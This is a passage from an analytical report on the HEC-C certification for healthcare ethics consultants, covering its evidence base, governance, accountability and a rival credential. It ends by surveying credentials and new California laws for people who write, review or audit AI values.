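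If the question is worded to ask what prevailing professional standards allow, she can truthfully answer that they allow the patient to refuse. The Commission could use this wording whenever a norm is controversial, with little harm to the test. A hospital that hired her would then need to understand that the certificate shows she knows the standard, and that she may not agree with it.

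## Does the credential pick out better consultants?

A consultant can know the prevailing standards and still run a consultation badly. To find out whether the HEC-C picks out better consultants, researchers would have to compare the quality of consultations by certified and uncertified people. Relias Media's *Task Force Aims to Grow HEC-C Program* credits the certification with advancing the quality of consultations. That may be right, but searches of PubMed and the web up to October 2026 found no study comparing the two groups, though the searches were not exhaustive.

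A good study would be hard but possible to run. Researchers could ask 50 certified and 50 uncertified consultants for the records of their last five consultations, and have each lead a meeting with actors playing the daughter and the doctors in the ventilator case. Raters would score the records and the meetings without knowing who was certified. The researchers would also have to match the two groups for experience, because certified consultants probably handle more cases than the average volunteer and may be better for that reason alone. A hospital can already see an applicant's experience on her CV, so the certificate adds information only if certified applicants do better than uncertified ones with similar experience.

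Researchers could instead check whether people who scored higher on the examination later did better consultations. This would work best if many candidates had failed, but the Commission certified nearly all of its early applicants. If later rounds were similar, the examination screens out few applicants, and any difference between certified and uncertified consultants comes mostly from who chose to apply.

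Either study would need a way to measure quality, and the field has no agreed one. Leslie and colleagues counted almost 25,000 articles on ethics consultation and found that very few explicitly addressed how to measure its quality. They use a framework that divides measures of health care into structure, process and outcome. In the ventilator case, the consultant's training is part of the structure, how she runs the meeting is part of the process, and whether the daughter and the doctors settle their dispute is an outcome. A certificate is evidence about structure, so it matters to the daughter only if certified consultants also do better on process or outcome.

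Later reviews found that researchers had often measured the quality of consultations but agreed little on what to measure. Yoon, Ong and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating assessment tools of the quality of clinical ethics consultations*, analysed 104 articles published between 1992 and 2019 and called the existing assessments "piecemeal". Some assessed the consultant's character or training, others the process, the decision or the hospital's support. According to the review *Clinical ethics consultations*, researchers who studied quality mostly used surveys, and most often asked whether people had found the consultation useful. But a patient's daughter or doctor may find a consultant useful because he took their side.

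### What early candidates thought

*What the HEC-C?* (Horner, Childress and colleagues, 2020) is the fullest assessment of the programme by people who went through it. The four professional ethicists who wrote it took part in the programme's first year, studied for the examination together, and then judged the programme against its own goals. Their paper is informed testimony rather than a test of the credential, because they did not measure anyone's consultations. They also belonged to an established clinical ethics programme, so they could say little about how the examination looks to a chaplain in a small hospital. Sophia Fantus, one of the four, said in *More Than 300 Clinical Ethicists Have Earned HEC-C Credential* that they had similar reactions throughout, but this is less striking because they had prepared together.

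They supported the programme as a beginning. For years the field had discussed accredited training, an entrance examination and peer review of consultants' work without knowing which to develop first. Claire Horner, the lead author, said that the examination gave the field "a solid base to build on". She also thought the examination had drawn attention to professional standards.

Their main doubt was how much passing the examination shows. Horner said it establishes a minimum of ethics knowledge but does not evaluate communication, efficiency or empathy. Fantus added that it does not reflect hands-on experience with difficult cases or skill in mediating conflict. Horner and Trevor Bibler also both knew of expert consultants who had not taken it.

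They also worried that candidates could meet the 400-hour requirement without ever taking part in a consultation. In *First Steps*, an editorial on the paper and its accompanying commentaries, Dudzinski (2020) agreed that this was a weakness and suggested requiring a certain number of hours at the bedside. Horner's team also recommended separate basic and advanced certificates, and thought that accrediting training programmes might improve quality more.

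Dudzinski knew nobody who thought that 400 hours of mixed activities and one examination were enough, but she defended the programme. ASBH chose to let in the many people who already did the work rather than set strict requirements at the start. Alexander Kon compared this with certification in hospice and palliative medicine, which first accepted doctors with varied training and, over more than a decade, came to require an accredited fellowship. Dudzinski expected the HEC-C to raise standards indirectly, because people with little education in ethics would seek more of it.

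Preparing for the examination could plausibly improve consultants, but that would not show that the credential picks out better ones. A nurse who spends three months studying surrogate decision-making may well become a better consultant, even if the examination results do not distinguish her from a weaker colleague who also passes. Researchers could test for this improvement by scoring consultants before and after they prepare. Preparation would still help only the people who decide to take the examination.

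### The dispute over multiple choice

The Commission's members replied to these criticisms in 2020. Antommaria and colleagues wrote that multiple-choice testing had proved the most "valid, reliable, and defensible" of the available formats. A test is reliable if it gives consistent results, for example when two examiners grade the same candidate, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A test can be reliable without being valid, like a bathroom scale that always adds five kilograms.

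Antommaria and colleagues' evidence was mostly about reliability. They discussed the objective structured clinical examination as an alternative to a multiple-choice test. In these examinations, medical students typically go from room to room, dealing with an actor in each while an examiner scores them. They reported that the rating scales were of only intermediate quality, and that examiners using the existing tools for ethics consultants did not agree consistently across the range of ability. A multiple-choice test avoids this problem because every marker applies the same key.

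Some critics of the HEC-C wanted something like the clinical skills test that was then part of the American medical licensing examination, which used actors as patients. Antommaria and colleagues answered that critics of that test had found it lacking in evidence and poor value for money. This was a fair reply to anyone who assumed that a test with actors must be better. But the same standard applies to the HEC-C, and in their reply they cite no published evidence that people with higher scores do better consultations.

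Their argument about fairness was stronger. If one candidate meets a cooperative actor and a strict examiner, and another meets a hostile actor and a lenient examiner, their results are hard to compare. Cost is also partly a matter of fairness. An in-person assessment would raise the fee and add travel and hotel costs. A hospital might cover these for a salaried ethicist but not for a volunteer. A more thorough test could therefore exclude the people the low entry requirements were meant to admit.

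These arguments justify using multiple-choice questions to test knowledge, but they do not address an objection from the bioethicist Thomas May, reported by Dudzinski. May doubted that the field agreed enough on the content to test competence in it, and thought the questions might favour one method of consultation, such as mediation, over others that are equally accepted. Even perfectly consistent marking would apply any such preference to every candidate.

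### Judging consultants by their work

ASBH had already tried to assess what consultants do. *Quality Attestation for Clinical Ethics Consultants* (Kodish, Fins and colleagues, 2013) described a two-step process that began with consultants submitting a portfolio of their work. Those who passed would then take an oral examination based partly on their portfolios, according to The Hastings Center's *Improving the Quality of Clinical Ethics Consultants* (2013). For example, an examiner could ask why a consultant had recommended keeping a patient on a ventilator for ten more days, and what she would have done if the patient's daughter had refused to meet the doctors.

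In *A Pilot Evaluation of Portfolios for Quality Attestation of Clinical Ethics Consultants*, Fins, Kodish and colleagues (2016) tested the first step on 23 portfolios. They found the method feasible and the scores reasonably widely spread. An assessment needs some spread to tell candidates apart, but a mix of strict and lenient raters can produce it even if the portfolios are equally good. Magnus, in *Finding the Right Tools for Assessing Quality of Clinical Ethics Consultation*, pointed out that raters in the pilot had not received consistent training.

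He also thought the task force had probably been wrong to decide so early who had passed. To check the portfolio scores, researchers need to see whether people with poor portfolios also do badly in the oral examination, but people who have been told they failed are unlikely to volunteer for it. If only successful candidates take it, nobody will find out how many good consultants the portfolio stage rejected.

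The best figures on agreement between raters come from a related tool. Researchers at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large public hospital system for veterans, designed it to score the written record of a consultation. As Pearlman, Foglia and colleagues explain in *Ethics Consultation Quality Assessment Tool*, raters assess the record's statement of the ethical question, the information gathered, the analysis and the conclusion, then judge the record as a whole. Magnus reports 43% agreement between raters on a four-level scale and 74% when they chose only between pass and fail.

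If these are simple percentages, they overstate the raters' reliability, because raters sometimes agree by luck. Two people who scored records at random on four levels, using each level equally often, would agree 25% of the time, and two people who chose pass or fail by tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. If each of them passed 80% of records at random, they would agree on 68% (both passing 64% and both failing 4%), which is close to the figure for trained raters. So 74% could reflect a moderately good tool or a rather poor one, depending on how many records the raters passed. About one record in four would pass or fail depending on who read it, which is a serious problem if someone's credential depends on the result.

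Magnus notes that the raters agreed more as they received more training. In *Training to Increase Rater Reliability When Assessing the Quality of Ethics Consultation*, Pearlman, Alfandre and colleagues (2018) developed a short course that taught raters to match experts' scores. Such a course can make raters more consistent by teaching them the experts' view of a good consultation, but that view may be mistaken.

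A written record also shows only what its author chose to include. A consultant could bully the daughter for an hour and then write a clear, well-argued note about the agreement they reached. Having every candidate write about the same invented case would make their work easier to compare, but it would not show how they treat people, and raters would still have to agree on the grades.

Simulated consultations come closer to the real work. In the Assessing Clinical Ethics Skills (ACES) project, observers watch a consultant lead a meeting with actors and score specific behaviours. They mark each item on Loyola University Chicago's *Assessing Clinical Ethics Skills (ACES) Scoring Rubric* as done, not done or done incorrectly. The first item is whether the consultant introduces herself and explains her role to the people in the room. Two observers can agree on this more easily than on whether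 the meeting was good.

The ACES pass mark applies to people observing a consultation, not to the person conducting it. In *What Is the Minimal Competency for a Clinical Ethics Consult Simulation?*, Wasson, Adams and colleagues wanted to know whether users of a training website could recognise good and bad consulting in a video about a dispute over futile treatment. A committee used a version of the Angoff method and results from 31 pilot users to set the pass mark at 24 correct answers out of 31. The tool's designers decided by agreement which answers were correct.

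An observer can therefore pass after getting seven items wrong. If a second observer got seven different items wrong, the two would disagree on 14 of the 31, and both would still count as competent. That much disagreement may be acceptable in a class, where a teacher can replay the video and discuss the differences, but it would be hard to defend to a candidate who had just lost a credential. Wasson and colleagues say that using the pass mark outside the training site needs further investigation. The trade article *Ethicists Strive to Make Training for Consults More Consistent* reports that ethicists at Loyola use the programme to train people who do consultations and sit on ethics committees.

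One of the commentaries that Dudzinski summarises, by Stolper and colleagues, described training in moral case deliberation, a method in which a facilitator guides a group's discussion of a case. The trainees learned by doing and were assessed throughout, but their teachers still had trouble telling who was good enough.

*Conceptualizing and Fostering the Quality of CES Through a Dutch National Network* describes efforts in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and elsewhere to improve quality through national networks instead of certification. A network can help a weak service improve without first deciding who deserves a certificate, so disagreement between assessors matters less than it would in an examination.

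### Do consultants agree with each other?

Poor agreement between raters could mean that the tools are crude or that experienced consultants disagree about what a good consultation is. If the consultants disagree, a better tool would not help much. Researchers could investigate this by giving many consultants the same case and comparing their recommendations. If 90 out of 100 recommended ten more days on the ventilator followed by another meeting, examiners could reasonably expect a competent consultant to consider that plan. If the 100 split evenly among four plans, examiners would find it hard to justify a low mark for choosing any one of them.

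*Emotional Responses in Clinical Ethics Consultation Decision-Making* (Dahò, 2025) reports a survey of 52 consultants in the United States and Europe, each of whom described a challenging case from their own practice. About 12% were uncertain about their decision, and 5% said they would change it in hindsight. The survey cannot show whether the consultants would have agreed with one another, because each chose a different case. Their confidence also doesn't show that they were right, since consultants seldom get clear feedback on their recommendations. But the survey suggests that thoughtful practitioners remain unsure about some of their own cases, which examiners should remember when they look for a single best answer.

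### Trials of consultation itself

Researchers have tested whether consultations make a difference, sometimes by assigning patients at random. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2014), in *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation*, studied three surgical intensive care units at National Taiwan University Hospital. Between December 2009 and April 2012, doctors and nurses there requested consultations for 62 patients. The researchers randomly assigned 33 to receive one and 29 to usual care, which could include family meetings and help from social workers. Two patients in the consultation group did not get a consultation, and four in the usual-care group did, but the researchers analysed all patients in their original groups.

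| Outcome | Consultation group (33) | Usual care group (29) |
|---|---|---|
| Reached consensus on the goal of care | 28 (85%) | 7 (24%) |
| Died before leaving hospital | 26 (79%) | 21 (72%) |
| Median days in intensive care after the conflict arose | 6 | 20 |
| Median days in hospital after the conflict arose | 7 | 21 |
| Median days in hospital in total | 25 | 70 |

The difference in consensus is very large, but the researchers defined consensus differently for the two groups. In the usual care group, the family and the staff had to agree on a plan. In the consultation group, it was enough for someone to follow an option the consultant had called acceptable. If a consultant listed stopping the ventilator as acceptable and the doctors then stopped it over a daughter's objection, the case could count as a consensus. The researchers also relied on staff to report whether there was a consensus,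 and the staff knew which patients had received a consultation.

The total length of stay is also misleading because it includes the time before the conflict, which a consultation could not have shortened. A rough estimate from subtracting the medians suggests that patients in the usual care group had already spent about 49 days in hospital before the conflict, compared with about 18 in the other group. The length of stay after the conflict is a better measure, and it still differed by two weeks.

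The trial found no statistically significant difference in survival, but it was too small to rule out an important one. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from a death rate 15 percentage points lower with consultation to one 28 points higher.

Earlier American studies by the physician Lawrence Schneiderman and his colleagues had similar findings. Chen and colleagues report that, among patients who died in hospital, those who had a consultation had lower costs, shorter stays and less life-supporting treatment. Since the results were similar in two countries, consultation can probably shorten the treatment of some dying patients.

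That does not show that the consultants gave morally right advice. About three-quarters of the patients in the Taiwanese trial died in hospital, so for many of them a shorter stay probably meant an earlier death. If the man on the ventilator dies after seven days instead of 21, the consultation may have spared him two weeks on a machine he would have hated, or deprived him of two weeks of life he wanted. The hospital would record the same result either way, and a consultant could produce it as easily by wearing the daughter down until she gave in as by helping her understand her father's wishes.

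Chen and colleagues knew of this difficulty. They discuss four outcomes that earlier researchers had proposed for judging a consultation: whether it was ethical, satisfied people, educated them and resolved the conflict. No one had reported an instrument for measuring whether a consultation was ethical. Chen and colleagues also cite the objection that a trial should not count saving money as a success, because it is not a goal of ethics consultation.

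None of this is evidence about certification. The Taiwanese researchers compared having a consultation with not having one, and they finished collecting data six years before the HEC-C existed. Their consultants all had doctorates and more than ten years of training in clinical medicine, and took over 20 hours of ethics courses a year. The result may be some evidence of what highly trained consultants can do, but it cannot show whether an examination would have identified them.

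A trial of the credential would have to assign cases at random to certified and uncertified consultants. It would probably need to be much larger than the Taiwanese study, because the difference between two consultants is likely to be smaller than the difference between having one and having none. The Taiwanese researchers took 29 months to find 62 patients in three intensive care units, so a larger trial would need many hospitals.

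## How much power does the credential have, and who controls it?

Hospitals can start asking for the HEC-C without proof that certified consultants are better. They need only enough certified people to choose from, and there are still few. An early count found 209 certified consultants. The total passed 300 in 2020, according to the trade article *More Than 300 Clinical Ethicists Have Earned HEC-C Credential*, and reached 779 by June 2023, according to Relias Media. In *One Letter Apart*, Ellen Fox counted 1,010 people in the credential's public directory on 2 August 2026.

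The 779 included everyone who had ever earned the credential by June 2023. The 1,010 includes only holders who chose to be listed in the directory, and it probably excludes people whose certificates have expired, such as a consultant who passed in November 2018 and let her certificate lapse five years later. The difference between the two figures therefore means that at least 231 people have passed since June 2023, and probably more.

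The directory lists fewer than 4% of the estimated 27,000 people who do consultations, and certified consultants are unevenly spread. In late 2020, two years after the first examination, 38 of the 133 consultants Wasserman and colleagues surveyed held the credential, and most of those respondents worked in large cities and teaching hospitals. A family may have a fair chance of meeting a certified consultant at a big teaching hospital but probably has almost none at a small rural one.

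### How a voluntary credential gains force

No licensing board covers ethics consultants, but employers can give the HEC-C certificate much of the force of a licence by requiring it when they hire.

Relias Media reported that by 2023 some hospitals were advertising for clinical ethicists with the words "HEC-C preferred". This partly answers Klugman's doubt that employers would care. "Preferred" is weaker than "required", but it still gives hiring managers an easy way to narrow a large pool of applicants. Chris Feudtner, who then chaired the Commission, said the credential had also led some health systems to advertise ethics consultation posts for the first time, because they will not post a job unless a recognised credential exists for it.

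A hospital can make a voluntary credential compulsory with a small change to its own rules. Under Loma Linda University Health's *Process for Authorization of Clinical Ethics Consultants (CEC) to Perform Consultations* (2023), the hospital decides who may do consultations. Trainees must be supervised by an authorised consultant, and consultants are "highly encouraged" to seek the HEC-C. If the hospital changed "encouraged" to "required", nobody could do this work there without the certificate, and the change would need no legislation. Custom can have a similar effect without any rule. CU Anschutz announced in June 2020 that all the ethics consult leads at its children's hospital had passed the HEC-C exam, and anyone hoping to become a lead could reasonably conclude that she should pass it too.

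In late 2022 an ASBH task force surveyed 134 certified consultants about what they had gained:

| What respondents reported | Share or number |
|---|---|
| Employer paid some or all of the fees | About half |
| Time off to prepare for and take the examination | One-fourth |
| Praise from a supervisor in a performance review | 23 people (17%) |
| A pay rise, a promotion or both after certification | 10% |

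So employers were fairly willing to pay a few hundred dollars for the examination but seldom paid more to those who passed. Even the 10%, about 13 people, may overstate the benefit, since some of them would have had a rise or promotion anyway. The task force had no comparison group of uncertified consultants and relied on self-reports. It also had a stake in the answers, because ASBH had set it up to expand the programme.

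Wasserman and colleagues had no such stake, and they found that holding the HEC-C did not significantly predict pay after controlling for experience and clinical doctorates. However, the credential was only two years old, and they had full-time salary figures for only about 60 people, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. They also found that paid consultants were 2.83 times more likely than unpaid ones to have the credential or plan to get it within a year. These results suggest that, at least early on, the credential did less to raise people's pay than paid ethics work did to lead them to seek it.

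ASBH has been trying to change that. Its task force promoted the credential through the American Hospital Association and a council of teaching hospitals, and studied why some experienced consultants refuse to apply. Feudtner hoped hospitals would copy each other. An executive whose hospital has no certified consultants may decide to get some after learning that a competitor has four, whether or not anyone has shown that certified consultants give better advice.

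Federal money could have a stronger influence than imitation, but a body other than the Commission may control access to it. In *COPACET and the Future of Clinical Ethics Accreditation*, Fox (2026) describes COPACET, a new non-profit she leads that plans to accredit clinical ethics fellowships. Medicare already reimburses hospitals for training nurses, pharmacists and chaplains in approved programmes. Ethics fellowships have not qualified because nobody accredited them, but Fox expects accredited ones to be able to apply. Nearly 80% of the programme directors in a survey she cites said they would probably seek accreditation. COPACET was still working on its standards in 2026. If it succeeds, it could have more influence than the HEC-C over who enters the paid profession, while the HEC-C would remain open to the volunteers who make up most of the workforce.

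### Who checks the certifier?

ASBH calls the Commission a "functionally autonomous" part of the society. In 2021 it had seven members, one of whom represented the public and did not work as a consultant. Bruce and colleagues describe a firewall under which ASBH pays for the Commission but does not control essential certification decisions.

This protects against some obvious abuses. ASBH's board should not be able to order the Commission to pass a friend or lower the pass mark in a year when fees are short. But the two bodies are still close. ASBH's board agreed to appoint the Commission, and in 2023 Mary Beth Benner was executive director of both. A founding member of the Commission chaired the task force set up to increase the number of certificates. So the people who guard the standard also want more consultants to meet it, and the programme depends partly on those consultants' fees.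 They have not necessarily lowered the standard, since a credential that everyone could get would soon be worthless to its holders. But patients have to rely heavily on the Commission's good faith, because its six members from the field can outvote the one who represents the public.

An outside body also checks the programme. Antommaria and colleagues wrote in March 2020 that the Commission was seeking accreditation that year from the National Commission for Certifying Agencies (NCCA). The NCCA later accredited the programme. O*NET OnLine gives no date for the accreditation, but Fox confirmed that it was in force in August 2026.

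The NCCA began in 1977, when the certification industry worked with the federal government to develop standards for voluntary certificates in health care. According to the Institute for Credentialing Excellence's *NCCA Accredited Program*, it now accredits more than 300 programmes, in fields from fitness to the skilled trades, and requires a yearly report from each. The institute, which runs the NCCA, says in *Accreditation* that an independent group checks whether a programme meets industry standards.

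Fox draws several requirements from the NCCA's standards and a similar international standard. A certifying body should base its examination on a study of the job, set the pass mark by a formal method, keep the assessment separate from any required course, and make public who governs the programme. It should also require people renewing their certification to show continued practice or take a new assessment. These checks are useful because a body that sold certificates to anyone who paid, or set its pass mark by intuition, would fail them.

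None of these requirements concerns whether the answers are morally right. A Catholic association and a secular one could each survey its own consultants, write an examination and set a pass mark by the Angoff method. Their answer keys might differ on whether a hospital may refuse to sterilise a patient who asks for it, yet both programmes could still meet every requirement on Fox's list. An accreditor that works across hundreds of occupations has no special knowledge of the ventilator dispute and would be poorly suited to settle it.

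The accreditor is also part of the industry it oversees. The Institute for Credentialing Excellence's *NCCA Commissioners* lists two public members and people from testing companies such as Pearson VUE and Meazure Learning, which reports HEC-C scores. A commissioner can recuse herself when her employer's client is under review. But most outsiders cannot tell a sound statistical adjustment from a poor one, so testing specialists end up judging each other's work, much as ethics consultants do.

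### What happens after bad advice?

Suppose a certified consultant tells the daughter in the ventilator case that the law requires her to accept the doctors' plan. It does not, but she believes him and stops objecting. A month after her father's death, a lawyer tells her the consultant was wrong.

The Commission's 2021 rules would have given her little help, because none of the grounds for revoking a certificate concerned the quality of a consultant's work. The rules offered a two-stage appeal, but only to applicants contesting a decision against them, and applicants had to pay their own costs even if they won. ASBH may have widened the grounds for revocation since then. Fox's comparison, which uses the handbooks available in August 2026, covers renewal and governance but has no entry for complaints or discipline.

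Renewal gives the Commission a chance to review a consultant's work, but the review may not be thorough. O*NET OnLine does not list re-examination as a way to renew, but Fox, citing the Commission's renewal handbook, reports that every route requires practice hours, re-examination or both. Hours of poor work would presumably count towards the practice requirement, including those the consultant spent misinforming the daughter.

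She might turn instead to ASBH's *Code of Ethics and Professional Responsibilities for Healthcare Ethics Consultants* (2014), which sets out seven duties. Consultants should be competent, act with integrity, manage conflicts of interest, protect confidentiality, contribute to the field, communicate responsibly in public, and promote justice in health care. The consultant who misstated the law seems to have breached the duty to be competent. But the code has no complaints procedure or penalties, and it names nobody who could hear her case. Antommaria and colleagues described staying within one's competence as a matter of "personal adherence" to the code, and supervision as the employer's job.

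That leaves her with the hospital, whose doctors she was disagreeing with. According to the code, consultants who work for a hospital may be reluctant to contradict someone powerful there. It recommends that they step aside or tell the family about the conflict at the start. Such a warning would help the daughter weigh the advice, but would not give her anyone else to complain to. She would have no board to write to if the consultant were a philosopher, but if he were also a nurse, she could write to the state nursing board, which might or might not regard ethics advice as nursing.

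A disciplinary panel would also need clearer rules than the code provides. In *Healthcare Ethics Consultants' Place in the World of Health Care 'Professionals'*, a summary of his article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, Schwab (2016) noted that the code uses the word "professional" 14 times in fewer than five pages without defining it. He argued that calling an occupation a profession tells people only that its members have taken on extra obligations, so a code has to spell out what those are. He thought most of the duties in ASBH's code could belong to any occupation. The first duty is also circular, because it tells consultants to meet professional standards, which the code was supposed to supply.

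In the article, Schwab tested whether a code was specific to its profession by substituting another one. Replacing medical care with "coffee" in the American Medical Association's principles gives baristas a duty to support access to coffee for all people, which is absurd, so those principles, though vague, contain something specific to medicine. The ASBH code's "Be competent" applies just as well to a barista. ASBH adds some detail by pointing to its own *Core Competencies*, but Schwab doubted that the whole field had accepted them. He also objected that the code confuses privacy with confidentiality. A consultant keeps confidentiality by not repeating what the daughter told him, but it is unclear what respecting her privacy requires, since he can hardly do his job without asking her personal questions.

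Schwab's criticism is fair when applied to the duty of competence, but less so for other parts of the code. Under the code, a consultant with a strong moral objection to assisted reproduction should withdraw from such cases and should not take a job where they come up routinely. A consultant who must disclose confidential information should reveal only the minimum necessary. A panel could apply both rules. Schwab thought the code took a clear position on when to disclose confidential information, and he wanted ASBH to improve the code rather than abandon it.

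Enforcement could punish dissenters whom the field needs. If a consultant told the daughter that the hospital's futility policy was unjust, the hospital might complain that he had departed from accepted standards, and a panel of his peers might agree. The Commission could reduce this risk by acting only on failures that people with different moral views would recognise, such as misstating the law, breaking a confidence or hiding a conflict of interest. The daughter's complaint alleges a failure of this kind. Even a successful complaint would have limited effect, because a consultant who lost the HEC-C could legally keep practising without it unless his employer objected.

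### A rival credential with almost the same initials

Where no law controls a title, anyone can offer a similar one. Fox at first took the initials HCEC-C for a typing error. They stand for "Certified Health Care Ethics Consultant", a credential from the American Institute of Health Care Professionals (AIHCP), a private company that sells continuing education. According to AIHCP's *Health Care Ethics Consultant Continuing Education Program*, students take five self-paced courses for a total of $850, plus textbooks, and pass an online examination in each. They can then apply for the title.

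| | HEC-C | HCEC-C |
|---|---|---|
| Required courses | None | Five, with possible waivers |
| Assessment | One supervised examination | Open-book examinations, one per course |
| Practice needed before certification | Yes | No set number of hours |
| Based on a study of the job | Yes | None identified |
| Outside accreditation | NCCA | None identified |
| Length of certificate | Five years | Four years |
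| People in the public directory, August 2026 | 1,010 | 1 |

Fox holds the HEC-C and compares the two programmes by the kind of standards she had recommended a decade earlier, so the HEC-C predictably does better. But the differences are mostly matters of fact that anyone can check. The HCEC-C is much like a certificate of course completion, except that it expires. AIHCP also lists approvals from several state nursing boards, and a hurried manager could easily miss that these cover its courses as continuing education, not the ethics credential.

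AIHCP's directory lists only one holder of the rival certification, which suggests that it has hardly caught on, although information about it had been online since at least 2024. That directory is opt-in too, so there may be other holders. The risk of confusing the two credentials matters more than the number of holders, since a doctor who reads "HCEC-C" under a recommendation to stop a ventilator is unlikely to ask what the extra letter means. Promotion of the HEC-C has not reduced the confusion. A 2026 notice from the Chaplaincy Innovation Lab called it "the only certification of its kind" and credited the examination with improving patient outcomes, but there is no good evidence that it does.

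ASBH owns registered trademarks in the Commission's name, the credential's full name and the abbreviation "HEC-C". Fox takes no position on whether AIHCP's title raises a legal problem, but notes that lawsuits are slow and costly and that many confusing names don't infringe a trademark. A trademark also protects only a name and doesn't restrict who can do the work. Someone who failed the HEC-C could take AIHCP's courses and sign her notes with the initials of its credential, and no licensing board could stop her.

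Fox recommends that hospitals specify which ethics consultation certificates they accept, as they commonly do with cards for cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) training. Several reputable organisations issue CPR cards, and cheaper ones are sold online. She also recommends that hospitals confirm each certificate with the body that issued it. This advice is sensible and takes little effort to follow for a hospital with a credentials office and an ethicist to consult. If a hospital has no other ethicist, the applicant may be the person best able to tell the two certificates apart.

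## What credentials exist or are proposed for people who set or review AI values?

New American laws set rules for people who audit AI companies, but not for people who decide what values an AI system should have. Work on AI values includes three jobs. An author writes the values that a company trains its system to follow. A reviewer judges whether those values are good. An auditor checks whether the system, or the company that built it, meets an existing standard.

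Suppose the daughter in the ventilator case asks a chatbot whether she should let the doctors stop. The author had to decide in advance whether the chatbot should give her an opinion or explain the considerations and leave the choice to her. A reviewer might object that a frightened person deserves a direct answer, or that no company should influence this decision for thousands of families at once. An auditor would ask the chatbot similar questions and count how often it followed the author's rule. A chatbot that always followed a bad rule would still pass the audit.

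### Authors and reviewers

Some AI companies publish the values they want their systems to follow, as Anthropic does in the constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI does in its Model Spec. Amanda Askell, who has a doctorate in philosophy, wrote most of the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026. That degree is good evidence of skill in ethical analysis, but no law required her to have it.

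Reviewers don't need a credential either. A company can ask its own staff, outside academics or members of the public what they think of the values it sets for its AI, and it can ignore their answers.

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt suggested in 2019 that governments consider licensing developers of high-risk AI. He thought it odd that states license professions such as medicine but not the people who build systems to supplement or replace those professionals' judgment. Such a licence might not cover a philosopher who writes the values for a company's AI but none of its code. Someone may have proposed a credential for people who write AI values, but neither the recent state laws on AI auditing nor the White House's agreement with AI companies creates one.

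### Certificates in AI governance and ethics

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership body for people who work on data protection, has offered individuals a certificate in AI governance since 2024. Candidates don't need a particular degree or any work experience. They take a multiple-choice examination on how AI systems work, which laws apply to them, and how an organisation should manage the risks of building or using them. A successful candidate should know, for example, what European law requires of a company that uses AI to screen job applicants, but doesn't need a view on whether a company ought to screen people this way.

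The engineers' association IEEE runs a programme called CertifAIEd, which is closer to ethics. It trains assessors to judge AI products against IEEE's criteria for transparency, accountability, privacy and bias. This takes some ethical analysis, since an assessor may have to decide whether a rejected job applicant has received an adequate explanation. But IEEE chose the criteria, and an assessor who thinks the privacy criterion is too weak still has to apply it.

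### California's register of auditors

California will go beyond voluntary certification in January 2029, when it will become illegal to carry out certain AI audits without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the requirement into law as AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. The law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

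This registration is in effect a licence, but applicants do not have to take a test. An auditor, which may be a person or a firm, must give the agency:

- its name and contact details
- the California laws under which it does audits
- any relevant certifications or accreditations it holds
- a description of its services in no more than 500 words
- a written procedure for its audits

The written procedure is the most demanding item because the auditor must name the standards it uses and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid. A firm that claims it can detect biased answers, for example, would have to explain how it knows its method works, though it may black out trade secrets. The certifications are much less demanding, since an applicant who holds none can apparently still register. The state will publish the information with a notice that registration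 is not an endorsement.

AB 1405 does require the people a firm assigns to an audit to "collectively possess" the knowledge and skills needed, including any specialised expertise. A lawyer and an engineer could therefore make up for gaps in each other's knowledge. The law does not require the agency to check this before it registers a firm, so enforcement will probably depend on complaints. Any member of the public can report misconduct. The agency may then investigate and can remove the auditor from the register or refer the case to the Attorney General. The daughter in the ventilator case had no comparable place to complain about a hospital's consultant.

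The rules on independence are more specific. An auditor may not check its own earlier work or take on a client if another interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. A firm may not assign someone who, within the past 12 months, worked for the client in a job with real responsibility for the subject of the audit. The rules are looser about auditors going to work for clients. Earlier drafts barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting one only while the audit is under way. An auditor who hopes to work for an AI company after the audit could still have a reason to go easy on it.

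Licensed accountants must still register, but they satisfy the law's rules on competence and independence if they follow their own profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, the state's accountancy board investigates. The examination accountants pass to get their licences tests accounting and auditing, not judgment about how a chatbot should respond to people.

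The agency may adopt further professional standards, including standards of competence. It could presumably use this power to require auditors to hold a certificate such as the IAPP's, much as a hospital can require the HEC-C instead of only encouraging it.

### An optional higher tier

Newsom signed a second law, SB 813, on the same day. Under the law's text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency will accredit some auditors that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems by designating them as independent verification organisations. Senator McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary, and developers don't have to hire one of these organisations.

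Designation requires more evidence than registration. An applicant must submit qualifications that demonstrate its competence, along with the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. The agency has to consider whether the applicant employs people with "sufficient technical expertise" and is independent of the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay it at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and these must take account of conduct that casts doubt on an organisation's integrity, objectivity or competence.

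Much depends on criteria the agency has not yet written. It must set up working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety. It must also consult others "as appropriate" from a list that includes universities, unions and consumer groups. Ethicists could take part through a university, but the law does not reserve a place for them. If the groups consist mainly of engineers, they will probably define expertise in technical terms.

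Companies may hire these organisations partly for legal protection. An early draft of SB 813 gave a developer a defence against some lawsuits if an approved body had certified its model. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. Under the final law, an audit that follows one of the agency's standards is relevant to a lawsuit but does not decide it. An auditor's competence will therefore matter to people who sue developers.

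SB 813 gives the agency until January 2028 to write its criteria, and AB 1405 gives it until January 2029 to open the register. These deadlines may already be out of date, because on 18 September Newsom ordered the state to move some of them forward by about a year, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The order also raises the possibility of placing verification organisations inside the leading AI companies.

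A third California law, SB 1119, comes closer to questions of value. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have independent child safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. An auditor judging whether a chatbot is safe for a lonely 13-year-old may have to decide how it should talk about sex, self-harm or a quarrel with a parent, which takes more than knowing how the software works.

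### Compulsory audits in Illinois

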